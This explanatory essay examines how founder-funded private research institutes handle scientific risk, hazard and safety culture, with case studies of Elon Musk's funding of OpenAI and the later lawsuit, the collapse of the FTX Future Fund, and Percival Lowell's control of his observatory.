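# How founder-funded private research institutes shape risk appetite and safety culture

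## What founder-funded institutes, risk appetite and safety culture are

A founder-funded research institute is a private body that does its own research and gets most of its money from the person who set it up. It may be a charity or a company. Some founders direct the work themselves, while others hire a director and keep a seat on the board. An institute's patron is the person or family whose money it could not replace. An institute has single-patron dependence if it would have to shrink sharply or close if one giver stopped. Wealthy Americans have founded such institutes since the nineteenth century, at first for astronomy and medicine and now also for artificial intelligence (AI). A few of the newest aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Admirers say that one rich giver can back ideas too early or too odd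 for a government agency. Critics say that an unelected giver may choose the research questions, decide how much risk to accept and keep failures quiet.

Before the Second World War, large foundations were the main patrons of American academic research, according to the historian Robert Kohler in *The Management of Science*. Government and industry spent more, but on research that they designed and did themselves. Universities and medical schools spent about $31 million on research in 1940 ($513 million in 2013 dollars), almost all of it from foundations, donations and endowments (capital given permanently to an institution, which spends the returns), according to Stephan (2015) in *The Endless Frontier*. In a 1945 report since reissued by the National Science Foundation (NSF, 2023), Vannevar Bush, the head of the government's wartime research office, proposed such an agency and warned that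 private money for medical research was shrinking while research became more expensive. The NSF opened in 1952. The budget of the National Institutes of Health, the federal medical research agency, grew from $25 million in 1948 to about $400 million in 1960, and private donors pulled back. The Rockefeller Foundation decided in the early 1960s that basic science was now the government's responsibility. New fortunes later came from software and finance. The United States had 66 billionaires in 1990 and 613 in 2021, according to Robert Conn, who led the Kavli Foundation, a large donor to science, in *Why Philanthropy Is America's Unique Research Advantage*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. In 2024 philanthropy paid for an estimated $27.0 billion of research at American universities and nonprofit organisations, 21 per cent of the total, compared with $63.3 billion from the federal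 government, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Science Philanthropy Indicators Report 2026* (2026). Neither figure includes what founders spend on research inside their own companies.

### Institutes and their neighbours

A company's research laboratory is funded by the company's sales. AT&T, for example, paid for Bell Laboratories out of its telephone business. A venture-backed start-up gets its money from investment funds, which buy shares in the hope of selling them at a profit. If one fund drops out, the managers can look for another, but they have to show each fund how it could earn a return. A government laboratory depends on money approved by a legislature. The US federal government spent $142 billion (in 2017 dollars) on research and development in 2023, of which $61 billion went to its own laboratories and research centres, according to *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion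 in 2023*, a bulletin from NCSES, the NSF's statistics office.

Grant-making foundations are the most similar organizations, since their money may also come from a single fortune, but they pay other people to do the research. The Rockefeller charities once included both kinds. Scientists at the Rockefeller Institute did their own medical research, with department heads free to choose their problems, while the Rockefeller Foundation, as Kohler describes, gave money to universities and other bodies. The difference matters when something goes wrong, because in a founder-funded institute the patron's own employees run the experiment. A university has its own rules about dangerous work whoever is paying, and if it loses a grant it carries on with other money.

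An institute whose founder has died and left an endowment is a borderline case. Carnegie Science, which Andrew Carnegie founded in 1902, still quotes its founding mission, "to advance investigation, research, and discovery". Such an institute remains founder-funded as long as the founder's capital supplies most of its income, but it has no patron, because nobody is left who could stop paying. Its trustees now interpret a founding document instead of trying to please the founder. This is true only if the founder handed over the capital, since one who promises an endowment and pays it in yearly instalments is still a patron. In Kohler's account, American universities had grown so much by the mid-1920s that the Rockefeller Foundation, with its fixed endowment, could no longer dominate academic science as a whole. An institute whose costs outgrow its endowment has to look for outside grants,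 and may eventually stop being founder-funded.

The other hard case is a company owned by the person who pays for its research. Whether it counts as a founder-funded institute depends on where the money was made. Rockefeller University's *From Patronage to Policy* recounts how Thomas Edison and Henry Ford put the profits of earlier inventions into private laboratories at their own companies. Customers ultimately paid for that research, so these were company laboratories, however closely the owner watched them. A company that sells little or nothing, and that its owner keeps running with a fortune made elsewhere, is a founder-funded institute in everything but legal form. Its status can change from year to year as products begin to sell or outside investors come in. A founder who holds most of the votes in a company that other people finance has a great deal of power there but is not its patron.

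### Two kinds of risk

Scientific risk is the chance that research fails and its money is wasted, while hazard is the chance that research harms people, including people who had no say in it. An institute's risk appetite is how much of each its leaders will knowingly accept, and the two amounts have to be described separately.

Praise for private money nearly always concerns scientific risk, not the risk of people getting hurt. Conn, for instance, says philanthropists tolerate more risk than government does, meaning that they support ideas at an earlier stage. Even this tolerance may be weaker than it sounds. Adam Falk, the president of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, also speaking of scientific risk, said at a meeting recorded in the National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) that tolerating risk means tolerating "actual failure", and that the boards of philanthropies "often love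 risky things that are guaranteed to succeed".

Suppose an institute's director has two proposals. One team wants to spend fifteen years listening for radio signals from other civilisations. It will probably hear nothing, but the work will harm nobody. The other team wants to grow a large stock of a dangerous virus to test a vaccine. Every competent laboratory can do this, so the work will almost certainly succeed, but a leak could kill people in the next street. A director who funds the radio search and delays the virus work until the building has better containment is bold about scientific risk and careful about hazard. A director who does the reverse protects the patron's money but puts the neighbours in danger.

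Patrons are entitled to risk their own money, but they cannot consent to danger on behalf of strangers. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) quotes a textbook of English criminal law as saying that whether a risk is reckless depends on the social value of the activity as well as the likelihood of harm. A patron is badly placed to judge the social value of a project that he founded an institute to pursue. AGI makes this judgement even harder, because the more likely a system is to work, the more damage it could do.

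Risk appetite covers only the risks that leaders knowingly accept. If the alarm on a virus freezer fails every month and nobody has told the director, he has not accepted that risk. Whether he finds out depends on the institute's safety culture.

### Safety culture

The term "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. An advisory group of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) introduced it in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl reactor explosion. The term spread quickly, but it had no settled definition and there was no guidance on how to assess it. The group tried to fix both problems in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), also known as INSAG-4, which defined the term as the characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants "receive the attention warranted by their significance", as an overriding priority. For research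 institutes, safety culture can be defined more simply as the shared habits that determine whether people notice dangers, report them and act on them, even when doing so sets back the work.

Attitudes are invisible, so the group looked for visible signs of them. Because it expected every organisation to reply "But this is what we do already", it added some pages of questions, meant to aid self-examination rather than serve as a checklist. According to the group, a good plant has a safety unit outside the ordinary chain of command that reports to senior management, and it does not base rewards on output alone. Its managers treat errors mainly as something to learn from. They punish gross negligence and repeated failings, but never in a way that teaches people to hide mistakes. They also invite outside scrutiny. A shorter set of questions for research organisations covers whether researchers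 state the limits of their results, whether they report misuse of their work, and whether they can appeal if the first person they tell does nothing. The group wrote these questions for laboratories whose findings are used in reactor safety analyses, and they contain little about dangerous experiments. The power plant questions are a better guide for laboratories that run such experiments.

Reason called the IAEA definition something of a "motherhood" statement because it set out an ideal without the means of reaching it. He wanted something a manager could build. He argued that adults seldom change their values when told to, but managers can change practices, and people who work in a certain way come to believe in it. To show what was at stake, he compared airlines. In 1995 they flew much the same aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet a passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident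 was 42 times higher on the worst carrier than on the best. Reason judged that safety culture explained most of the gap, but he did not measure how much of it came from money or national conditions.

Reason's safety culture has four working parts (reporting, just, flexible and learning), which together produce an informed culture.

In a reporting culture, people report their own errors and near misses. Reason drew the conditions for this from two aviation schemes. Staff report when they have little fear of punishment, when the office that collects the reports keeps names confidential and has no power to discipline anyone, when they hear what came of the report, and when the form is easy to fill in. The American scheme, which NASA runs for pilots and others, received more than 30,000 reports in 1995. An observer at an institute can count the reports and ask whether the person who reads them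 has the power to dismiss the person who wrote them. A year with no reports is more worrying than a year with fifty. Small institutes are at a disadvantage because, as Reason notes, a small company can hardly guarantee anonymity. Reports also do not prevent accidents by themselves. In a Swedish study that Reason cites, a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from the workforce but did not significantly reduce accidents. After staff were trained in what counts as an incident, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, though accidents were as frequent as before.

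Reporting depends on trust, which Reason (2000) argues in *Human error* requires a just culture, where everyone understands which acts deserve blame. To decide whether an act does, he recommends a substitution test, which asks whether an equally qualified person in the same situation would probably have done the same. If so, blame is pointless. Reason thought that perhaps nine in ten unsafe acts would turn out blameless. An observer can check whether a written rule exists, who decides on punishment, whether colleagues take part and whether there is an appeal. A better check is to find out what happened to the people who reported the last few incidents.

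A flexible culture lets knowledge outweigh rank under pressure. Researchers who studied an American aircraft carrier found that senior petty officers guided lieutenants during heavy flying, and that the ordinary hierarchy returned when the deck was quiet. A comparable test for a laboratory is whether a technician may halt an experiment that the director wants, and whether any technician has done so. Informality alone does not make an institute flexible in this sense. The carrier's flexibility depended on strong discipline beforehand and heavy investment in training.

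Reason considers learning the easiest part of a safety culture to set up and the hardest to make work, because it has to end in reform and something more pressing always turns up. The evidence of learning is in written records of what each inquiry recommended, when managers adopted it, and how much that delayed the schedule.

An institute has an informed culture if the people in charge know its current dangers. Reason would ask a board whether safety comes up at its regular meetings, which member is responsible for it, and how many layers of management separate the person who gathers safety information from the chief executive. He would also ask whether that person's job is a promotion or a resting place for "spent forces". In a founder-funded institute, it also makes sense to ask the patron directly what nearly went wrong in the past year.

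Reason warned that an organisation can have all of these parts and still lack a safety culture, and that anyone convinced they have a good one is almost certainly mistaken. He also held that an ideal safety culture keeps working "regardless of the leadership's personality or current commercial concerns". That standard is hard to meet in an institute whose leader is also its funder.

### Openness and accountability

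Openness of results means publishing findings, data, code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model, which let anyone with the necessary computers run it). Openness to inspection means letting outsiders see failures, dangers and internal decisions. An institute may publish every paper without disclosing a fire in its building, and a weapons laboratory may admit government inspectors while publishing nothing. Publishing results can create a hazard if they would help someone do harm, but inspection seldom does because inspectors can keep information confidential.

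Accountability exists where someone outside the institute can demand an explanation and impose a consequence. The IAEA group mostly used the word to mean clear duties and reporting lines inside an organisation, but it was writing about an industry in which legislators and regulators already oversaw every plant. Research institutes often have no such oversight. The early foundations, in Kohler's words, "were not accountable to the electorate", and fear of public criticism was the main restraint on their officers. American charities do answer to the tax authorities, more strictly if they are private foundations, which under US tax law include most charities funded by a single source. A company with a single owner has no other shareholders to complain. Replacing the patron with an endowment doesn't create accountability either, because trustees who depend on nobody's money may have nobody to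 answer to.

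## How dependence on one patron works

A patron who could close an institute has power over it even if he never threatens to. How much power he has depends on more than the size of his gifts. Resource dependence theory is the standard account of the other factors. Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed it in *The External Control of Organizations*, with case studies of Israeli managers and American defence contractors.

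### Resource dependence theory

The theory builds on Richard Emerson's 1962 argument that power belongs to a relationship rather than a person. Jaquette's lecture notes, *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, express this as P(B over A) = D(A on B), meaning that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. That dependence rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. A professor is in a weak position if her work needs a grant that only one foundation would give, but not if five other foundations would pay for the same work or if she could do it without a grant.

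A patron also depends on his scientists, because he may want a discovery that only they can make. His advantage over them is their dependence on him minus his dependence on them. Emerson listed four ways for the weaker side to narrow the gap. It can want less, find other suppliers, make itself more valuable to the stronger side, or band together so that the stronger side has nobody else to turn to. An institute's staff can band together by making a credible threat to resign as a group.

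Pfeffer and Salancik applied this to organisations. An organisation depends heavily on an outsider if it badly needs what the outsider supplies, if the outsider can decide freely who gets it and how they use it, and if few others could supply it. An organisation can badly need something that takes up little of its budget. A university spends little on electricity, for example, but could not open its laboratories without it. The power company still has no say over the research, because it cannot simply refuse to sell. A patron can usually stop giving for any reason or none, and attach any condition he likes.

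A patron's power works mostly through appointments. According to *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008), a review of the theory and its evidence, people who control a vital resource use it to influence who gets the top jobs, and they tend to choose people like themselves. Inside the organisation, influence goes to whoever brings in the money. Jaquette's example is the University of Nebraska Omaha, where the biggest source of support was a local business community headed by Warren Buffett, and business professors had more say than their colleagues. In a founder-funded institute, the equivalent is the person the founder contacts directly.

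An organisation can do what its supplier asks, but Nienhüser notes that this invites more demands, because the supplier learns that asking works. It can also look for other suppliers, try to gain influence over the current one, or control what the supplier knows by withholding information or giving the impression that it has already complied. Controlling information should worry patrons most, because staff who depend on them completely have the strongest motive to do it.

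Nienhüser judged the theory broadly well confirmed, but noted that Pfeffer and Salancik never worked out when an organisation will give in and when it will resist. Wry (2013) recounts in *More than a Metaphor* that Pfeffer later complained his idea had become little more than an "appealing metaphor". The theory is therefore more useful for deciding what to check about an institute than for predicting what it will do. It also fits founder-funded institutes awkwardly, because Pfeffer and Salancik thought that an organisation's surroundings usually explain far more of what it does than its individual leaders do. A founder-funded institute's surroundings consist largely of one person, whose divorce or tax bill can affect it more than anything happening in its field.

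### What to ask about an institute

Given this theory, the obvious first figure to look up is the share of an institute's spending this year that one person provides. A total since the founding can mislead, because an early patron may have paid for nearly everything when the important decisions were made.

Another measure of dependence is how long the institute could run if the patron's money stopped. This is roughly the cash it can spend freely divided by its monthly costs, including leases and employment contracts, which can't be cancelled quickly. A director with eighteen months of cash has time to look for another funder, but one with two months has to start dismissing people.

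An institute that depends on one patron should be able to name specific donors who could replace them. Many founders set up institutes because ordinary funders were not interested in the subject, and other donors may hold back from a project they see as somebody else's. Patrons also sometimes die without a plan for who will take over. When Howard Hughes died in 1976, a court had to settle who would control his medical institute.

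The patron's influence also depends on whether he sits on the board or is chief executive. A patron with no role in the institute can threaten to stop paying, but this is a crude threat, because carrying it out would wreck the institute he has funded. On the board, he can vote, read the board papers and help choose the director. As chief executive, he makes the daily decisions, and nobody at the institute is well placed to bargain with him.

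### What a pledge is worth

Suppose an institute spends $100 million a year. Endowments commonly pay out about 5 per cent of their value annually so that inflation doesn't erode the capital. The institute would need an endowment of $2 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.05) to stop depending on its patron.

Suppose the institute has no endowment and depends on pledges. Its patron has $4 billion, almost all in one asset, and has promised $1.6 billion, which looks like enough for sixteen years at $100 million a year. If the asset falls by more than 60 per cent, he can no longer keep that promise. A 70 per cent fall would leave him with about $1.2 billion, $400 million less than he promised. He would probably cut his gifts long before that.

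He would still fall short if the crash came later. After five years, he has paid $500 million and owes another $1.1 billion, but the crash shrinks his remaining $3.5 billion to $1.05 billion, ignoring investment growth. Falls of this size are quite possible for the kinds of fortune that now fund AI research. The patron of the Astera Institute, an AGI project, made his money in cryptocurrency, and the Chinese company DeepSeek started out on the profits of its founder's hedge fund.

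An endowment can lose value too. If $2 billion spread across many markets fell by 30 per cent, the institute could spend only $70 million a year and would have to make painful cuts, but it would survive. The protection depends on the trustees selling whatever the founder gave them. If they kept the endowment in the founder's own asset, it would fall by 70 per cent along with his fortune, to $600 million, and would support $30 million a year.

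Rising costs do the same damage more slowly. If the budget grows by 10 per cent a year, the $1.6 billion lasts ten years instead of sixteen. OpenAI's expected costs grew much faster than that.

### OpenAI and Elon Musk, 2015 to 2018

OpenAI is now a company with outside investors and a valuation of $852 billion, but it began as a charity funded by donations. Lawsuits have made much of its founders' correspondence public. A January 2026 ruling by federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, published on FindLaw as *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, sets out the undisputed facts.

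Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Elon Musk founded OpenAI in December 2015 because they thought someone other than Google should develop AGI. Their founding principles were that the technology would benefit the public, that they would seek to open-source it, and that nobody would profit privately. Altman and Musk became co-chairs. According to OpenAI's (2024) statement about its relations with Musk, Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk wrote that this would sound hopeless, proposed announcing $1 billion, and offered to cover "whatever anyone else doesn't provide". The announcement said that donors had committed $1 billion.

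OpenAI received about $133.2 million in charitable contributions between 2016 and 2020, or 13 per cent of the announced sum, according to tax filings it cited in its motion to have the case decided without a trial (OpenAI, 2025). Musk gave roughly $38 million. Of this, $12.7 million paid the office rent from September 2016 to September 2020, and most of the rest came in quarterly gifts of $5 million, which ended in 2017.

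Musk supplied a little under 30 per cent of the gifts over five years, but OpenAI seemed more dependent on him in 2017. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints Brockman's notes of a conversation that November, in which Musk complained that he had not expected to be "70% of the cash contributions" and that other people named on the website had given nothing. The 70 per cent is Musk's own estimate, recorded by Brockman, but it is a better guide than the five-year share to how much the founders thought they needed him.

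OpenAI says Musk also drew on the institute to help Tesla, his car company, asking in early 2017 for a team to help fix its self-driving program. Brockman, Sutskever and two colleagues spent significant time on it, and Musk then hired one of them, Andrej Karpathy, for Tesla. OpenAI published this account during a lawsuit, so it may have left out details that favor Musk. If the account is accurate, Musk, as both patron and co-chair, got the staff's time without having to threaten anyone.

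Meanwhile, OpenAI's costs were rising quickly. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In his November notes, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018. Four quarterly gifts of $5 million from Musk would have covered about 13 per cent of that.

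The founders began to discuss a for-profit arm that could take investors' money. After a July meeting, Brockman reported that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might no longer be. On a September call, Musk talked about moving from a non-profit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" but legally a company, with the non-profit surviving in some form. That month his wealth manager registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose.

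Musk and his co-founders fell out over who would control the company. OpenAI (2024) published the emails in a second statement that December. Musk wanted to be chief executive and to have the right to appoint four directors, against three for his co-founders together. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly and he would have about a quarter of the influence on an eventual board of sixteen. His go-between, Shivon Zilis, reported that he insisted on a share of 50 to 60 per cent.

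On 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that these terms gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". The day before, they had been on the verge of a final commitment. They admitted that they had never raised several important concerns because they were afraid of harming the relationship or losing him as a partner, and that financial return had swayed them more than it should have. The email is unusually direct evidence that dependence on a patron can keep founders quiet even on a question they think might decide the world's future.

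Sutskever and Brockman also disagreed with Musk's claim that their ability to leave was their greatest power. In Emerson's terms Musk had a point, since he could not build AGI without researchers. But the two replied that once it was close to AGI, the company would matter more than any individual, and leaving would achieve nothing.

Musk answered nine minutes later. "I will no longer fund OpenAI until you have made a firm commitment," he wrote, meaning a commitment to stay and keep it a non-profit. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. Musk's quarterly payments stopped, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operations until OpenAI found other money.

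Musk met nearly all the conditions that Pfeffer and Salancik look for, including supplying most of the cash and being completely free to withhold it. His threat still failed because OpenAI could turn to another donor, Hoffman. Hoffman's help gave OpenAI more time but could not have covered the billions of dollars the founders now thought they needed, so they still had to find that money without Musk.

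By OpenAI's account, Musk asked through Zilis that winter for two more board seats and a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some time, but they never agreed. At the end of January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on a path of certain failure relative to Google, and that unless things changed his engagement would "drop to near zero". He favoured attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose revenue would pay for the research. The others refused, and he resigned from the board on 20 or 21 February (court documents differ on the date). He agreed to keep donating and advising, and over the next three years he gave just under $10 million more, for the rent.

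### The for-profit arm and the lawsuit

In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered in an email whether OpenAI's big donors knew. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back". Altman sent Musk draft terms in August and a draft announcement the following March, and got no reply to either. When OpenAI announced the venture on 11 March 2019, Musk asked only that it make clear he had no financial interest in the venture.

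The new subsidiary, OpenAI LP, capped what investors could earn, at a total of more than $250 billion. The non-profit moved all of its employees and substantially all of its intellectual property into the subsidiary. In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in return for up to $20 billion of the profits. Microsoft also became the exclusive supplier of cloud computing and got an exclusive one-year licence to one model, which OpenAI could not open-source during that year. The move fits Emerson's account, since OpenAI escaped one supplier by finding another, though the new one also set conditions. In September 2020, the month of his last payment, Musk wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

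Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023 and sued in 2024. He claimed that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI stay non-profit and open source, and that Altman and Brockman had reassured him in late 2017 while planning something else. His best evidence was Brockman's private notes from 6 November 2017. Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the non-profit, because if they formed a company three months later "then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit from him".

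OpenAI replied that Musk had wanted a for-profit himself and left because he could not control it. It said the notes show that Brockman and Sutskever considered Musk's demand that they formally commit to the non-profit, but did not accept because they decided it would be dishonest to do so and change course later. The full notes partly support this, and they record Sutskever's feeling that pushing Musk out would be morally wrong. But they also include the line "the true answer is that we want him out", and the judge thought a jury could read them as showing an intention to deceive. Musk's account is weakened by the fact that he discussed a company in 2017 and then registered one.

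OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to sue because he had given mostly through donor-advised funds. In these accounts, a sponsor such as Fidelity owns the money, and the donor takes a tax deduction but can then only recommend where the money goes. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers rejected this argument. The sponsors had made the gifts on Musk's recommendation, so he could still try to enforce any conditions he had attached. The ruling may give patrons power over an institute long after it has spent their money, but only if they can prove that there were conditions.

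During the three-week trial, Altman testified that nobody should control AGI alone, whatever their intentions, and that Musk had abandoned the project and put it in a very difficult place, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk told the jury that it was "not OK to steal a charity". He also testified that he had left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Musk's lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and was selling the Picassos.

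On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The limit was three years, so the question was whether he knew, or should have known, of the alleged wrong before August 2021. Musk said the breach was not complete, or at least not visible to him, until Microsoft's 2023 investment removed the limits on profit. OpenAI pointed to the end of his regular gifts in 2017 and to the subsidiary it set up in 2019. The jury was only advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. Neither the jury nor the judge ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a promise to their patron.

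Musk called the result a calendar technicality and announced the next day that he would appeal (The Decoder, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"*, 2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because when the time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeal courts rarely overturn a jury on those (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). She said that there was substantial evidence for the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

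### When the patron fails

Musk chose to stop paying, whereas the FTX Future Fund lost its patron without anyone choosing it. Its main source of money was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The fund opened in February 2022 to support work on the long-term future, including AI safety. Its staff said they would give at least $100 million that year and could in principle give up to $1 billion. By the end of June they had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

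In the second week of November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and FTX did not have the money. Bankman-Fried had been worth an estimated $16 billion at the start of the week. On 10 November the fund's whole team resigned, writing that there were probably "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A New York jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

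The fall at FTX was close to 100 per cent and took days, compared with the 70 per cent assumed in the worked example above. Grantees who had been promised money but not yet paid had gaps in their budgets, and some had already hired people on the strength of the promise. Those who had been paid were also at risk, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover money it gave away. In December, FTX's new management invited recipients to return theirs. The Alignment Research Center, a small AI safety group, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several related projects, eventually agreed to pay the bankruptcy estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX in 2022.

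Other grantees looked for a replacement patron. The main one in this field was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It invited applications from people who had lost their grants. It also paused most of its new commitments in the area and prepared to raise its standards, because FTX's collapse had left much less money for the same work.

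## Who chooses the research questions

A patron who keeps funding an institute can set its agenda in three ways. He can order the staff to work on a question. He can hire people who already think as he does. For example, a founder who favours brain-inspired AI, as Astera's does, can recruit people who have spent their careers on it. Or he can say nothing, and the staff will guess what he wants and work on that. Orders leave written records and hiring preferences show in who works there, but this guessing leaves almost no evidence, and the staff may not notice they are doing it.

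It is reasonable for a founder to hire researchers who share his interests, since a cancer institute needs staff who are interested in cancer. It becomes a problem when they also have to agree with his conclusions. Both happened at an observatory in Arizona whose founder funded it, directed it and was its most famous observer.

### Lowell Observatory

Percival Lowell came from a rich Boston family. He had managed trust funds, run a cotton mill and written books about Japan and Korea before he took up astronomy in his late thirties. At Christmas 1893 an aunt gave him a French book on Mars. It described the thin lines that the Italian astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli had seen on the planet and called *canali*, which can mean channels or canals. By the end of January Lowell was planning to pay for an expedition in time for the planet's close approach that October.

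Percival Lowell had his answer about the lines on Mars before he began to observe them. *A complicated relationship* (Putnam and Sheehan, 2021) recounts that on 22 May 1894, just before leaving for Flagstaff, he told the Boston Scientific Society that the lines were probably "the work of some sort of intelligent beings". On 19 June he wrote in his logbook, "With the best will in the world, I can certainly see no canals." By the end of July, after a month at the telescope, he had a theory that Mars was ageing and drying, and that its inhabitants irrigated strips of vegetation. In November he wrote that he could see the web of lines around one region "because I know it is there". His map of Mars had 184 named canals. Edward Emerson Barnard, the leading planetary observer of the day, studied Mars in September 1894 at Lick Observatory in California, through a telescope twice as wide as Lowell's.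 He saw a great deal of detail but no straight narrow lines.

James Keeler and George Ellery Hale of the Astrophysical Journal thought several articles Lowell sent them were substandard and banned him from the journal, according to *Treading Carefully*, Sheehan's (2019) history of the observatory's staff. Keeler complained that Lowell "draws no line between what he sees and what he infers". Most scientists with a theory like this would have had to persuade an editor to publish it, but Lowell started his own publications, the observatory's Annals and later its Bulletins. He also kept writing for magazines and the journals that would still accept his work. A salaried astronomer in his position would have had to change his methods or his profession. Lowell's brother, A. Lawrence Lowell, thought that professionals distrusted him partly because he had started in middle life and belonged to no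 other institution (*Biography of Percival Lowell*, 1935). The brother admired this independence, but it also meant that no colleague had the standing to stop him.

In August 1896 Lowell turned a new 24-inch telescope on Venus. To reduce the false colours its lens produced, he covered all but an opening of 1.6 to 3 inches. He saw dark lines radiating like the spokes of a wheel, which nobody had reported in three centuries of observation. He concluded that Venus always kept the same face to the Sun and had no clouds, but thick cloud hides its whole surface. Sheehan thinks the tiny opening made the telescope work like an instrument for examining the eye, and that Lowell was probably drawing the shadows of blood vessels in his own retina.

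Lowell's assistants also saw traces of the spokes, though only his devoted secretary, Wrexie Leonard, drew them as boldly as he did. Sheehan compares Flagstaff with the Paris hospital of the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot, whose staff never dared contradict him and showed him the symptoms they thought he wanted to see. There is no sign that Lowell ordered anyone to see spokes. But when Barnard, who did not work for Lowell, visited for six days in 1898, he saw no markings on Venus, while a Flagstaff assistant saw the usual ones on the same nights. This was a rough test, because Barnard had expectations of his own and the air was mostly bad.

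### The dismissal of A. E. Douglass

Andrew Ellicott Douglass tested ten places in Arizona and picked the Flagstaff site for Lowell. He was mainly in charge of the research from 1897, when a breakdown kept Lowell away from most astronomy for four years. In 1898 Douglass told critics in print that nobody had a right to object to the Venus markings unless they observed through air nearly as good as Flagstaff's, but that same year he privately admitted to Barnard that he was losing faith in the markings.

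He had noticed that the double canals on Mars, pairs of parallel lines that Lowell thought were real, appeared mostly when the air was unsteady. So he made artificial planets, disks whose markings he knew, and studied them through a telescope. Most of the fine detail that observers recorded on the disks was not there. If trained observers could see lines on a blank part of a disk, then the lines they saw on Mars were weak evidence of canals.

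After about a year, Lowell told Douglass to stop the experiments because they "cast doubt on some observatory publications". He later relented and asked him to find out whether single lines on an artificial planet tended to look double. When Lowell came back in 1901, he sketched one of the disks himself and drew a double line where there was a patch of shading.

Douglass wrote in confidence to William Pickering, the Harvard astronomer he had worked for in Peru. Pickering shared his low opinion of Lowell but advised him to stay, because there were few paid posts in astronomy. On the day he wrote to Pickering, Douglass also wrote to Lowell's brother-in-law, William Lowell Putnam, who ran the observatory's business affairs. He said Lowell hunted for facts to support his speculations, and he feared that "it will not be possible to turn him into a scientific man". The letter was confidential,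 but Putnam eventually showed it to Lowell, who dismissed Douglass in July 1901.

Douglass's dismissal was not simply punishment for an unwelcome result, since many employers would dismiss someone for such a letter. But the letter grew out of the experiments, which Lowell had already halted once because of what they implied. Douglass stopped drawing canals on Mars once he no longer believed in them. He went on to found the Steward Observatory at the University of Arizona.

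### The staff who stayed

Lowell at first wanted no more assistants. He hired Vesto Slipher in 1901 only because he had promised a former employee he would. Carl Lampland followed in 1902 and Slipher's younger brother Earl a few years later. All three stayed for about half a century.

In Sheehan's account, Lowell's three assistants were technicians who gathered data for his projects. Arthur Adel, a physicist who joined the observatory long after Lowell's death, said Lowell had wanted assistants who would do what he told them, not people with ideas of their own. Earl Slipher's drawings of Mars were almost indistinguishable from Lowell's. The other two believed in the canals but drew only a few blurred bands and streaks, and they mostly left that kind of observing alone.

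They also published little, much of it in the observatory's own Bulletin. Lampland took thousands of photographs of nebulae, comets and planets. In 1948 a commission of the International Astronomical Union formally asked for them to be published, but most were still unpublished in Flagstaff when he died three years later. Sheehan traces this caution partly to the Venus affair, which taught the staff to publish only what they were sure of. But Lowell was only one cause of the low output. Lampland was also a perfectionist who hated drawing conclusions, and after Lowell died in 1916 his widow fought over the estate until 1925, which left the observatory very short of money.

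The staff did report findings that counted against the founder's theories. In 1924 Lampland and a visiting physicist, William Coblentz, detected heat coming from the dark side of Venus, which Lowell had thought was covered in ice. Lampland first assumed that Coblentz had made a mistake. After checking, he remarked on what the result might do to "P.L. theories", and they published it. Two years later he co-authored a paper giving temperatures for Jupiter of about −130°C. Lowell had believed that the planet was still hot inside and that its clouds boiled up from the core. The paper reports only that the temperatures are low and that there is little evidence of internal heat. Lampland's loyalty did not lead him to suppress data, but he left others to interpret them.

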